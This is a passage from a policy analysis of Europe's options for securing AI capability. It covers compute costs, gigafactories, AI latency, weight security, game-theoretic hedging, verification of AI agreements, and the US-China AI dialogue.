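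The Europeans appear to have influenced the wording slightly, since the final text has a footnote saying that some signers use the term artificial intelligence. The definition of sensitive technologies remains broad, covering anything that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage if they stole or acquired it. The declaration is not binding, and Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* notes that it provides no money and guarantees Europe no share of chip production or data centres.

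Members of Washington's alliance seem to keep some freedom after signing. Within days, Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with China, and Singapore's prime minister discussed practical cooperation there. This makes the State Department's draft letter against "duplicative initiatives" look less threatening, at least for now. But the countries Europe would most need in a coalition of its own, Japan, South Korea and the UK, have all signed. The EU will find it hard to organise them against American pressure while they are helping Washington run its alliance.

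The EU can still bargain with its signature, because an alliance to protect chip supply looks incomplete without the Netherlands and Germany. Europe loses almost nothing by delaying. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that participants discussed what five working groups could deliver over the next six months. Before signing, the EU could ask for one specific result from these groups, such as a promise that no member will cut off another member's hospitals and emergency services from AI without 30 days' notice.

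## Building and keeping AI capability in Europe

Bargaining can fail, so European states also have to decide how much AI they want to be able to run without anyone else's permission. They could build a frontier model together, train a somewhat weaker one for government use, maintain the means to deploy a good model in an emergency (AI latency), or specialise in AI for factories and robots.

| Strategy | Rough cost | Time | Protection | How it could fail |
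|---|---|---|---|---|
| European frontier model | €100–200 billion for hardware | Four years or more | Against most threats, if it keeps up | It falls behind, or Washington stops chip exports |
| Near-frontier model for state use | Up to about €35 billion | One to three years | Confidential work and essential services | It misses flaws that a rival's model finds |
| AI latency | €1–2 billion | Days to switch models, months to train one | Continuity during a cut-off | Good open-weight models stop appearing |
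| Industrial AI and robotics | €3 billion of projects announced | Five to ten years | Income and bargaining power | China does it better |

The first three costs are rough estimates that rest on the assumptions below.

### What a frontier project would need

The EU's planned AI gigafactories are a starting point. The Future Society's *Future-Proofing EU AI Gigafactories* estimates that each will have the computing power of roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It projects that the largest foreign data centres will have about 50 times as much by 2027–2028, and possibly 200 times as much by 2030.

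Fifty times as much computing power is 5 million H100-equivalents. If €30 billion pays for seven sites of 100,000 each, one H100-equivalent costs about €43,000, including its share of the building, and 5 million cost about €214 billion. Computing power gets cheaper every year, so the bill might be half that. Chips become outdated in about five years, and spread over that time the hardware would cost €20–40 billion a year, or roughly a tenth to a fifth of the EU's annual budget.

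An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so 5 million would need 7 gigawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, so 3 to 4 gigawatts is a better guess. President Macron wrote on 1 December 2026 that France had 0.9 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2025 and had reserved 25 gigawatts for new ones. France may therefore have the electricity, but connecting a site takes years. In Poland, a data centre takes an average of 49 months, including about 25 waiting for official decisions, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Europa zbuduje siedem gigafabryk AI. Polska chce zgarnąć jedną z nich*.

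Two thousand specialists at €500,000 each would cost €1 billion a year, much less than the hardware. Hiring them could still be hard if the project had to follow civil-service pay scales. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends near-industry pay even for AI experts inside government.

This estimate may be too high, because developers use much of their hardware to serve customers. Chinese developers have also stayed about seven months behind the Americans with far less compute. At the low end, the Centre for Future Generations cites an Epoch AI estimate that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models from 2027. A billion dollars might pay for one training run, but not for the failed experiments before it or the better model expected a year later.

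Accepting a lag makes the project much cheaper. The efficiency of frontier-scale training improves by an estimated 2.5 times a year, so matching a frontier model two years late would cost about €34 billion instead of €214 billion.

Europe could also combine the sites it has. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) examines distributed training, in which data centres in several countries work on one model and exchange their results. This would avoid relying on one very large power connection, though slow links between sites can waste computing time. All seven gigafactories together would have 700,000 H100-equivalents, or 14% of the capacity of the largest foreign site in 2027–2028.

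Even a successful model might not pay for itself. World Commerce Review's *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* argues that Europe lacks the large customer base, cloud companies and private finance that a developer needs to recover its training costs. Governments would then have to subsidise the model for as long as they wanted it to stay competitive.

### What Europe has funded

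European programmes are much smaller than this, and their headline figures mix public money with private investment that may never come. In February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the programme with the largest figure, InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion, mostly from companies. The table shows more specific programmes as of early December 2026.

| Programme | Announced | Public contribution | Status |
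|---|---|---|---|
| AI gigafactories | €30 billion | €1 billion available from the EU; about €3 billion in national pledges | Bids were due on 12 November; decision expected in early 2027 |
| European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) | Over €1 billion | Computing time, still under study | Start planned for April–June 2027 |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | An open model with over 400 billion parameters | Up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year | Winner chosen in June 2026 |
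| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | €50 billion | Not settled | In preparation |

#### The gigafactories

The EU has promised €5 billion of the roughly €10 billion in public money planned for the gigafactories, but Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that only €1 billion is available now. The rest depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which politicians have not yet agreed on.

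Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI* reports that 18 of the EU's 27 member states have pledged about €3 billion in total for AI gigafactories. National funding has to match the EU's contribution, so governments need to find another €2 billion before the EU can spend its full share. The Dutch government wrote in March that its budget had no room for the commitment.

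Construction of the data centres has not begun, and some of the companies that would benefit doubt the business model. The tender requires equal capacity for training and running models, but industry experts put demand at 30% training and 70% running. The think tank interface points out that American data centres of this kind often rely on a frontier developer as their main customer, and Europe has too few such developers. A state preparing for a cut-off mostly needs capacity to run models for hospitals and ministries, so relaxing the equal split would suit both it and the companies.

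#### EFAI and the open-model competition

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched EFAI with the European Commission on 2 December, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It will be a non-profit laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports an initial private commitment of €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. AMD, a founding partner, is an American chipmaker, so EFAI is less independent than its supporters suggest.

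The seven governments are considering adding 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously, or roughly a ninth of the chips in one gigafactory. EFAI plans to study models of the physical world, new training methods and simulation. This research could prove useful if one of those methods outperforms today's approach, but a ministry that lost access to its American model in 2028 could not expect EFAI to supply a replacement.

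The European Commission's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026) coordinates research, infrastructure and governance. France and Germany had earlier backed their own initiative with the same name. Counting each of these initiatives as a separate laboratory overestimates what Europe is building.

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge is more likely to produce a usable general model. The winning consortium, EUROPA, will make its model open to everyone (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*). EuroHPC JU (2026), which runs the EU's shared supercomputers, offered the winner up to 2.5% of their capacity. The EU's 19 smaller "AI Factories" are due to have at most 25,000 H100-equivalents each, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* (2025). If all of them reached that size, 2.5% of their combined capacity would be about 12,000 H100-equivalents.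 The competition uses machines taxpayers have already bought, so it adds little to Europe's total compute.

#### Mistral, private investment and new rules

Mistral's Large 4 model still trails the best Chinese open models. The company aims to have 1 gigawatt of computing capacity in Europe by 2030, according to HeadTopics' *Industrie*. That could power about 700,000 H100s, and newer chips would provide more computing power for the same electricity. If the Future Society is right, the largest foreign site could have the equivalent of 20 million H100s by then.

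Industrial AI has attracted more private interest. Hürriyet Daily News reports that BMW, Mistral and Siemens will build models for vehicle design and safety simulations, and that 80 companies presented about 30 technology projects worth more than €3 billion. The French presidency thinks projects by eight large firms could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035. This estimate gives only an upper limit, and the presidency has an interest in a high figure.

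The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund would invest in companies working on AI, chips and space. In *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, Gupta (2026) argues that the EU usually meets its targets when it buys something or guarantees a market, and misses them when it relies on private money, as this fund does. If that pattern holds, promising to buy computing time for hospitals would do more to build AI capability than announcing another fund.

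The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act, not yet in force, could determine which companies may provide much of this computing power. In March 2026 the heads of 25 European cloud companies asked for rules on ownership and "effective control" like those in EU defence funding, according to *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026). Such rules could shut out the clouds that offer the best models if they applied to every public customer. A narrower version covering only backup systems for essential services would still prevent an American parent company from switching off the backup along with the main supplier.

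### AI latency

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, argue that Europe can do without its own frontier model as long as it can quickly build a "good enough" one if it loses access to the best. They take the idea from Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but has the plutonium, industry and expertise to build them fairly quickly.

They propose a coalition of willing countries, each with a national centre of expertise such as Mistral in France or the AI Security Institute in the UK. The coalition would keep five things ready:

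- a permanent programme to adapt leading open-weight models and distil them into smaller ones
- shared data and computing power on European soil
- people who understand every stage of building a model
- governments that buy some open-source AI and regularly practise changing suppliers
- an agreement on when to activate the rest, which they compare to NATO's mutual defence clause

Possible triggers include sudden export restrictions and a loss of access that affects critical sectors. Ward-Jackson and McBride rightly warn that if governments argue about the trigger during a crisis, they will waste the time that latency is supposed to save.

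Staff who have practised could switch a ministry to an open-weight model within days, and adapting that model to the ministry's own documents might take weeks. Training a general model from scratch would probably take six months to a year, even with the chips, data and staff in place. Building the data centre first could add another four years. The American suspension of June 2026 lasted 18 days, so only an open-weight model that staff had already practised switching to would have helped.

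This version of latency is cheap. An installation of 25,000 H100-equivalents would cost about €1.1 billion at the price used above, and 300 specialists at €300,000 each would cost €90 million a year. Governments would save most of the €1.1 billion if they gained priority over an existing public supercomputer.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in several ways. AI latency needs constant renewal, because a "good enough" model from 2026 may be useless for cyber defence in 2029, whereas a bomb built to a 1960s design would still destroy a city. Japan also has its plutonium already, but Europe buys roughly 85% of its AI chips from Nvidia, according to The Next Web (2026), and could not buy more during an American export ban. Any chips it expects to use in a crisis have to be in Europe beforehand.

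A few nuclear weapons can deter a state that has thousands, because each one is so destructive. A weaker AI model can't deter a rival with a stronger one in this way, but it can keep public services such as benefits offices running and make an American cut-off of AI access less effective.

One advantage of AI latency over nuclear latency is that a country can test it. No treaty forbids a country to build a language model, and its engineers can use the capability every day. Japan cannot build a nuclear bomb just to check that its plan for making one would work.

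### Protecting a model from theft

A model's weights, its trained parameters, are just a file. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes. A spy could carry it on a pocket-sized drive or send it over an ordinary 1-gigabit connection in under two hours.

Nobody needs to steal an open model like the one EUROPA plans, but the theft of a more capable private model could do a state a lot of harm. The thief would get a model that cost billions of euros to train, and could remove its safeguards. It could also study the model to find weaknesses in the state's defences. If Russia stole the model that guards the Baltic state's networks, it could run a copy at home, try attacks until the model missed one, and then use that attack on a hospital.

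Secure data centres also make it easier to buy access to an American model, because its developer is unlikely to place a copy of its best model in a European data centre that foreign spies could enter. The Centre for Future Generations wants larger member states to support high-security sites for critical uses that can run only in designated public data centres.

One useful protection is a physical limit on how much data can leave the site. At 5 gigabytes a day, copying the 800-gigabyte file would take 160 days, but the site could still send out hundreds of millions of words of ordinary answers each day. The site would still need vetted staff, guards and a ban on personal drives, because an insider could bypass the network. A second site would keep the service running if a drone or a fire disabled the first.

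Security can conflict with the European preference for open models. Publishing a model weaker than China's open ones gives Russia nothing new, but a model that could find unknown flaws in hospital software would help attackers as much as defenders. Governments should therefore decide before training such a model whether they intend to release it. EFAI has yet to settle the licences for its models.

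### Build or buy

*Get over your X*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), calls for "just enough" independent technology to escape the most dangerous dependencies. It builds on the EuroStack, a proposal that treats digital technology as layers, with AI relying on cloud services, which in turn rely on chips. Europe would start by building in space, chips, cloud and AI. ECFR doesn't ask Europe to replace everything, which Ward-Jackson and McBride estimate would take $300 billion and a decade of investment.

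ECFR's strongest argument is that American law still binds Microsoft and Amazon, which limits how far Europe can trust their safeguards. Microsoft has promised to challenge any American order to shut down its cloud in Europe, and Amazon has created a European cloud led by EU citizens, but Anthropic's quick obedience in June supports ECFR's view. The plan's weakness is its reliance on the word "enough", since enough AI to process benefits might be far too little to defend the power grid.

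*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by a group of experts without outside funding, covers both building frontier AI in Europe and securing access to foreign systems, but puts access first because a European frontier project would cost so much. RAND Europe (2025) similarly advises the EU to make itself indispensable instead of seeking independence at every layer of the AI stack. The Record reports that the Commission will explore buying access jointly, which should help small states get better terms than a single ministry could. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* does not cover military AI, so it is more useful on economic dependence than on war.

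The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) presents findings from a consultation with more than 100 experts, which describe non-frontier models as "an imperfect substitute". The report also urges Europe to strengthen its own capability, so its warning is against relying on weak models and leaves room for building better ones.

These positions conflict mainly over what public bodies should use every day. Hospitals could do both by using the best American model and keeping a tested backup under European control. This would protect them well in normal times and partly in a crisis.

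Heavy investment in today's technology could also go wrong. Calcara, in CSDS's *The AI Storm* (2026), points to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, investors' doubts about AI spending and American opposition to data centres. He recommends concentrating on Europe's industrial strengths while gradually reducing dependence elsewhere. This makes economic sense, but better industrial robots will not protect ministries from intrusion.

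#### A rival one year ahead

If China, or Russia with Chinese help, had AI a year ahead of anything Europe has built, putting access to American models first would work best. Because these models lead Chinese ones, European defenders who could use them would have better tools than the rival. Defenders limited to "just enough" European AI would be behind.

If the rival is the United States, European states may lose access to American models. Latent AI capability would then help most, because good open-weight models trail the frontier by less than a year. A European model a year behind the frontier would be weaker than free Chinese models and useful mainly for confidential files. Industrial AI would help little during a short crisis.

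A near-frontier European model is therefore best seen as insurance in case Chinese and other developers stop publishing theirs. Building it also gives engineers the experience they would need to train a replacement.

#### A rival three years ahead

If time horizons kept doubling every four months, a three-year lead would mean nine doublings, or tasks 512 times as long. A follower whose AI could complete two-hour tasks would face a leader whose AI could complete tasks that take about six months of full-time work. This extrapolates far beyond what anyone has measured. Leading developers would probably have to stop selling and publishing their best models to keep such a lead, since followers have usually caught up in less than three years.

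Access to another country's frontier AI would be the only quick way to close the gap, and the supplier could demand a great deal in return. If the supplier were the rival, access would offer no protection. "Just enough" technology and latency could keep payments and records working, but they could not protect networks from an attacker this far ahead. Essential services would have to disconnect their most important systems and work by hand.

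A European frontier project would help only if it had started years earlier. To close a three-year gap in three years, it would have to advance at twice the leader's pace, making six years of progress in that time. Specialised factories might matter more, if the leader still needed their goods.

Europe should therefore pay now for access and for latency, meaning the standing ability to train a model when needed, since together they cost little and cover the more likely one-year case. The next priority is a near-frontier model for state use. A full frontier project makes sense only if several countries commit tens of billions of euros a year and secure the chips first. The case for spending more would become much stronger if Chinese developers stopped publishing strong models. Training a replacement takes up to a year even with everything in place, so the data centres and staff need to exist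 before those developers stop.

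## Preparing for the worst while seeking agreement

A reliable agreement not to use AI for coercion or attack would protect a small state better than any backup system. But a state that trusts such an agreement completely is vulnerable if the other side cheats. Preparing for that possibility limits the damage. It can also alarm the other side, which may then make its own preparations and trust the agreement less.

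### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why it is worse between countries than between neighbours. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But the large navy Britain needed to protect its imports could also cut off other countries' trade, so they had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended.

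Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether outsiders can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. A government can judge the first by asking whether it must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar an opponent spends on attack, and whether it would do better to strike first or wait. If outsiders can tell the difference between defensive and offensive measures, a peaceful state can protect itself without looking like an aggressor.

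| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive measures look like offensive ones | Arms races and pressure to strike first | Some mutual fear, but states can usually feel safe enough |
| Defensive measures look different | Aggression can succeed, but others get a warning | The safest situation |

Europe before the First World War came close to the most dangerous situation, because its leaders believed that attackers had a big advantage. Trenches and machine guns soon proved them wrong. False beliefs about AI could do similar damage.

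AI affects each kind of conflict differently. Cyber security is close to the most dangerous case, because the same model can serve attackers and defenders, and attackers probably have the advantage wherever repairs are slow. Nuclear-armed submarines are much less of a problem, because they are still hard to find and look different from the forces that hunt them.

The distinction between offensive and defensive measures is never perfect. Jervis points out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem defensive because they are used only when enemy aircraft arrive. Even a wall can help an aggressor by protecting one border while its army crosses another.

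### When cooperation is worth the risk

Suppose a state and its rival agree to limit dangerous AI development, and each can keep the agreement or secretly break it. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both keep it and 2 if both break it. If only one breaks it, the cheat gets 3 and the victim gets 0. Mutual cooperation is therefore the best outcome for both sides, but each fears being the victim. Jervis calls this situation a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit.

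Let p be the chance that the rival keeps the agreement. The state's expected payoffs are:

- keep the agreement: 4p
- break it: 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

Keeping the agreement is better when 4p is greater than p + 2, which means when p is above two-thirds.

A hedge is a measure that costs something now and limits the damage if cooperation fails. Suppose the state spends 0.2 on backup systems, which raise its payoff from 0 to 1 if it keeps the agreement and its rival breaks it. Keeping the agreement is now worth 4p + (1 − p) − 0.2, or 3p + 0.8, which is better than breaking it when p is above 0.6. The hedge therefore makes cooperation sensible for a state that is 65% sure its rival will keep the agreement. If the state is more than 80% sure, the hedge is not worth its cost.

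Hedges also give a state time to judge a rival's intentions before it reacts. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to see what a troublemaker on the Continent intended, because it was an island. Austria, which had strong neighbours, felt it had to react to every disturbance. A ministry that can run for a month without its foreign AI supplier is closer to Britain's position, because it doesn't have to respond to a disruption immediately.

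The rival makes the same calculation, and the state's hedge can make it more or less willing to cooperate. If the backups reduce the rival's payoff from cheating from 3 to 2.5, it needs to be only 57% sure that the state will cooperate before it does so itself. But if the hedge is a cyber unit that could also shut down the rival's power grid, the rival would suffer more if the state betrayed it, so its payoff as a victim might fall from 0 to −1.

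| The state's hedge | Trust the state needs | Trust the rival needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% |
| Backups that only protect | 60% | 57% |
| A cyber unit the rival fears | 60% | 75% |

A rival that is 70% sure the state will cooperate will itself cooperate in the first two cases but not in the third. Even a small loss of cooperation can make a hedge self-defeating. If the state is initially 70% sure its rival will cooperate, it expects a payoff of 2.8 from keeping the agreement without a hedge. With the hedge, it expects less than that if the rival's chance of cooperating falls below 67%, a drop of just over three percentage points.

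These payoffs assume that both governments prefer a working agreement to successful cheating. A government that believes AI could give it lasting dominance may value successful cheating at 5. Its expected payoff from breaking the agreement is then 3p + 2, which is higher than the 4p from keeping it, however much it trusts the other side. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round neither trust nor a hedge of the kind described above will solve it. The government will keep the agreement only if cheating is likely to fail. This is the main reason for verification, which is how parties check that the others are keeping an agreement.

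### Which measures look threatening

European states can do a lot to protect themselves before resorting to measures that would worry a rival. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Measure | What others could fear | How threatening |
|---|---|---|
| Faster patching, backups, practice in working by hand | Almost nothing | Very low |
| Drone interceptors and sensors near the border | Cover for an advance | Low |
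| Open-weight models on reserve computers | Losing a means of pressure | Low |
| Plans to withhold chipmaking machines | Slow but serious economic harm | Moderate |
| A European frontier model | Its use to find flaws for attacks | Moderate to high |
| Offensive cyber forces, or sabotage of AI projects under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | A surprise attack | High |

The ratings depend on which state is judging the measure. Russia has little reason to mind if a German ministry keeps a Chinese open-weight model as a backup, but Washington may see it as a step towards China. A government should therefore explain a measure differently to each audience, and show Washington that the model runs offline and handles no allied secrets.

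Jervis observes that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, while those that can't reach far into enemy territory are more useful for defence. A Baltic state could apply this by buying short-range interceptors and announcing where it will station them. It may still need to keep their exact positions secret in a crisis.

Rivals would be hardest to reassure about a European frontier model. Its owners could let foreign observers watch a team use it to repair public software, and promise to keep it away from offensive units, but the observers could not rule out that an intelligence agency had a second copy. The best reassurance might be to publish repairs quickly, because a state that wanted to exploit a flaw would keep quiet about it.

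### Twenty options and five futures

A government also needs to know which preparations are worth having if the worst never happens. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, looked for policies that would help Europe in all of five possible futures:

- **Plateau:** AI progress slows, and good models spread widely.
- **Big AI:** A few companies control the best systems.
- **Arms Race:** The United States and China compete, and safety comes second.
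- **Diplomacy:** A serious incident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to cooperate.
- **Takeoff:** AI systems fully automate AI research, and progress accelerates.

The researchers started with more than 40 policies. Seven of the centre's staff independently scored each one from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and judged how it would perform in each future. They also recorded their overall confidence in each policy and picked their ten favourites. The centre kept 20 policies that did well across the futures, giving extra weight to the confidence ratings and favourites. If three or more scorers thought a policy carried serious risks in a particular future, the centre marked it as potentially controversial.

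Six of the 20 measures aim to make Europe more competitive, seven to reduce its exposure to outside pressure, and seven to increase its influence on how the world governs AI. The centre rates six of the 20 as very urgent: a single EU capital market, better pay for AI experts in government, faster permits for data centres, AI-based cyber defence, research on making models harder to misuse, and basic safety science. It gives safety science top marks for urgency and feasibility and the lowest for difficulty. It rates the capital market as equally urgent, but gives it the lowest score for feasibility and the highest for difficulty.

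The method is a sensible way to sort a long list, but much weaker as proof that these are the right 20 policies. All the scorers work for the centre, which proposed the policies and acknowledges that the scores are subjective. The centre also warns governments against adopting only some of the policies, because they depend on one another. Yet it scored each policy separately and says the method does not capture those links.

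A search for policies that work in every future also tends to reject insurance against a single disaster. Suppose one policy is worth 3 in all five futures, and another is worth 12 in one future and nothing in the others. If the futures are equally likely, the second policy is worth 2.4 on average. If the future where it helps has a 30% chance, it is worth 3.6 and is the better choice. The centre gave the futures no probabilities, so its scores can't show which of two such policies is better.

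The scoring, which measures how well a policy would serve Europe, also lacks a separate score for how a rival would react to it, which matters for cooperation. Governments could easily add one and ask people who know Russian, Chinese and American policy to do the scoring.

### Measures that wait for a warning

Some preparations are too expensive or too provocative to start today but would make sense if the danger grew. European governments could agree now on which warning signs would trigger these preparations and when the preparations would stop.

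| Warning sign | Prepared response | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers publish no strong open-weight model for nine months | Start training a European model for state use | Strong releases resume and continue for a year |
| A supplier restricts European users but not users at home | Move hospitals and ministries to reserve computers | The supplier restores access and gives a written assurance |
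| Several unrelated attacks use flaws that the defenders' best AI can't find | Disconnect the most exposed systems | The defenders' tools can find those flaws |

A conditional measure is less alarming than a permanent one, because the rival can avoid it by behaving differently. It also prevents a long argument in a crisis. But the warning may come too late, particularly for the first response, because training a model is slow.

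A government also risks reacting to false alarms. Suppose two independent warning signs each give a false alarm in 10% of years and detect 80% of real threats. A government that acts on either sign will catch 96% of real threats but have a false alarm in 19% of years. If it waits for both, it will have a false alarm in only 1% of years but catch just 64% of threats. It should act on either sign when the response is cheap and harmless, such as testing backups, and wait for both before doing anything that might frighten a rival.

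Publishing the triggers would make them a better deterrent, but a rival could then stay just below them. Governments could publish the general conditions and keep the exact thresholds secret.

### What an agreement could cover

**Limits on dangerous AI development** would do the most to prevent a decisive advantage. Governments could cap the compute used in a single training run, or forbid AI systems from doing AI research without human supervision. A compute cap would need regular tightening, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. A ban on unsupervised research would be hard to define, since companies already let AI do much of the work while people check it. Binding limits also have little political support in Washington. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that President Trump told Asian and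 Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI.

**Incident channels** are easier, because they restrict nobody. Through them, one government warns another when an AI system has done something dangerous, so that the second doesn't mistake an accident for an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each country first has to make its AI companies report serious incidents to the government. The two governments then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on, and employ technical staff to handle the messages. A likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings gives the example of an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says that if an incident affected the control of nuclear weapons, the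 message should quickly reach both leaders.

A channel works badly if nobody believes the messages, and a government could use it to claim that a deliberate attack was an accident. A warning would be more convincing if the sender included technical details that helped the victim stop the attack, but those details might reveal how the sender's best systems work. Triolo thinks a channel's survival depends on how well it protects such information.

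**Shared evaluation** means that governments agree on how to test models for dangerous abilities, or test them together. The British and American institutes have already done this with a Chinese open-weight model, and they didn't need China's permission. Testing unpublished models would require the developer's consent. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that Europe offer its code of practice for general-purpose AI as a common standard, so that a company that followed it would also satisfy regulators in countries such as Japan or South Korea. This would give companies a commercial reason to support it. However, sharing tests can spread dangerous knowledge, since a detailed test for cyberattack skills can help someone train a model to attack.

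**Sharing the benefits** gives states a reason to keep the other promises. In the example with two states, raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 4 to 5 lowers the trust each needs from 67% to 50%, a bigger effect than the hedge had. The benefits could include guaranteed access to frontier AI for countries that don't build it, or joint work on vaccines and extreme weather. The Centre for Future Generations recommends starting with two or three scientific programmes that use existing AI and produce results within one to three years. These would build working relationships but would not compensate a country for giving up a military lead. Guaranteed access would be worth far more to a European ministry, provided the supplier couldn't easily withdraw it.

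### Verification through chips and data centres

Checks on compliance can change a government's incentives even if they sometimes fail. Suppose inspectors have a chance d of catching the government that values successful cheating at 5 and a working agreement at 4. If they catch it early enough for the other side to respond, both sides get 2. The expected value of cheating is then 5(1 − d) + 2d, or 5 − 3d, which is less than 4 when d is above one-third. Both sides would then prefer the agreement, though they would still need some trust.

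Frontier AI is easier to check than most software because training it takes many specialised chips. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100s needs about 140 megawatts of power, at the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier. A building that needs so much electricity and cooling is hard to hide.

1. **Count the chips.** Factories register each advanced chip, and its owner reports where it is. Inspectors compare the reports with sales records and visit a random selection of sites.
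2. **Check their location.** A trusted server sends a coded question to a chip, which answers with a secret key stored inside it. Signals can't travel faster than light, or 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away.
3. **Record the work.** The data centre keeps a log in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. Anyone who later changed an entry would break the chain.
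4. **Repeat some of it.** Inspectors pick parts of the log at random and run the same calculations again. If 1% of the entries are false and they check 300, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one.
5. **Test the finished model privately.** Encrypted methods could let inspectors measure what a model can do without seeing its parameters, and without showing the developer their test questions.

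Much of this is unproven at the scale and level of hostility an AI treaty would face. The Centre for Future Generations, which supports the idea, rates it as highly difficult and says it needs sustained research before use. A state that owns a chip can take it apart in a laboratory and might extract the key, then use that key to make another device look like the missing chip. Encrypted testing takes far more computation than ordinary testing, which is a serious problem for very large models. A genuine log can still omit machines that were never connected to it.

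Undeclared chips are probably the biggest weakness. Millions of chips are already in use without these features, smugglers move others across borders, and China makes some of its own. Suppose a country has 5 million advanced chips and inspectors miss 5% of them. Those 250,000 chips would be enough to fill two and a half of the EU's planned gigafactories. That might be too few to build the world's best model but enough to run a stolen one, or to continue training a model that the country had developed legally. As algorithms improve, the same hidden stock would become more dangerous each year.

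Inspectors would also struggle to tell permitted work from forbidden work. In modern training, a model often attempts millions of tasks and learns from the results, which looks much like serving customers. An agreement would need to specify which patterns of activity trigger a closer inspection. Companies would also worry that inspectors might steal their methods.

A limit on very large training runs looks easier to verify than a ban on a particular use of AI. Counting chips can't verify a promise not to let AI choose military targets, because the software may run on a small processor inside a drone.

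European states can test these methods without waiting for the United States or China. The operators of Jupiter, the public supercomputer in Germany, could invite a British or French team to check what it is running while a second team tried to hide a forbidden training run on it. If the inspectors missed the hidden run, they would be unlikely to find one at a rival's data centre.

### The US-China dialogue

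The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials from both countries then discussed AI at economic and trade talks in September.

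Presidents Trump and Xi formally established the dialogue in Washington later that month. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical apart from the American use of "super intelligence" for AI. Both governments promised another exchange by November and a channel for reporting AI incidents. But according to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to reveal.

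In a November speech quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said that the two sides also expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he told reporters that the two sides would continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, where the presidents met on 19 November.

The clearest result from Shenzhen concerns military AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent's account is a spoken summary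 by one side, and it leaves open what counts as a major action and how anyone would check compliance.

China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", but this needs better confirmation. It is unclear whether officials held the separate session of the dialogue that the two governments had promised for November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

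The rivalry limits what the talks can achieve. Two Chinese ministries objected to the mid-November American chip rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former White House security official quoted by VOA, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He points out that China is close enough to the American frontier in AI to believe it can catch up.

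The talks may last anyway, because each side can learn from them. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who say that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Beijing can presumably learn about the United States too, so both governments have reason to attend but say very little.

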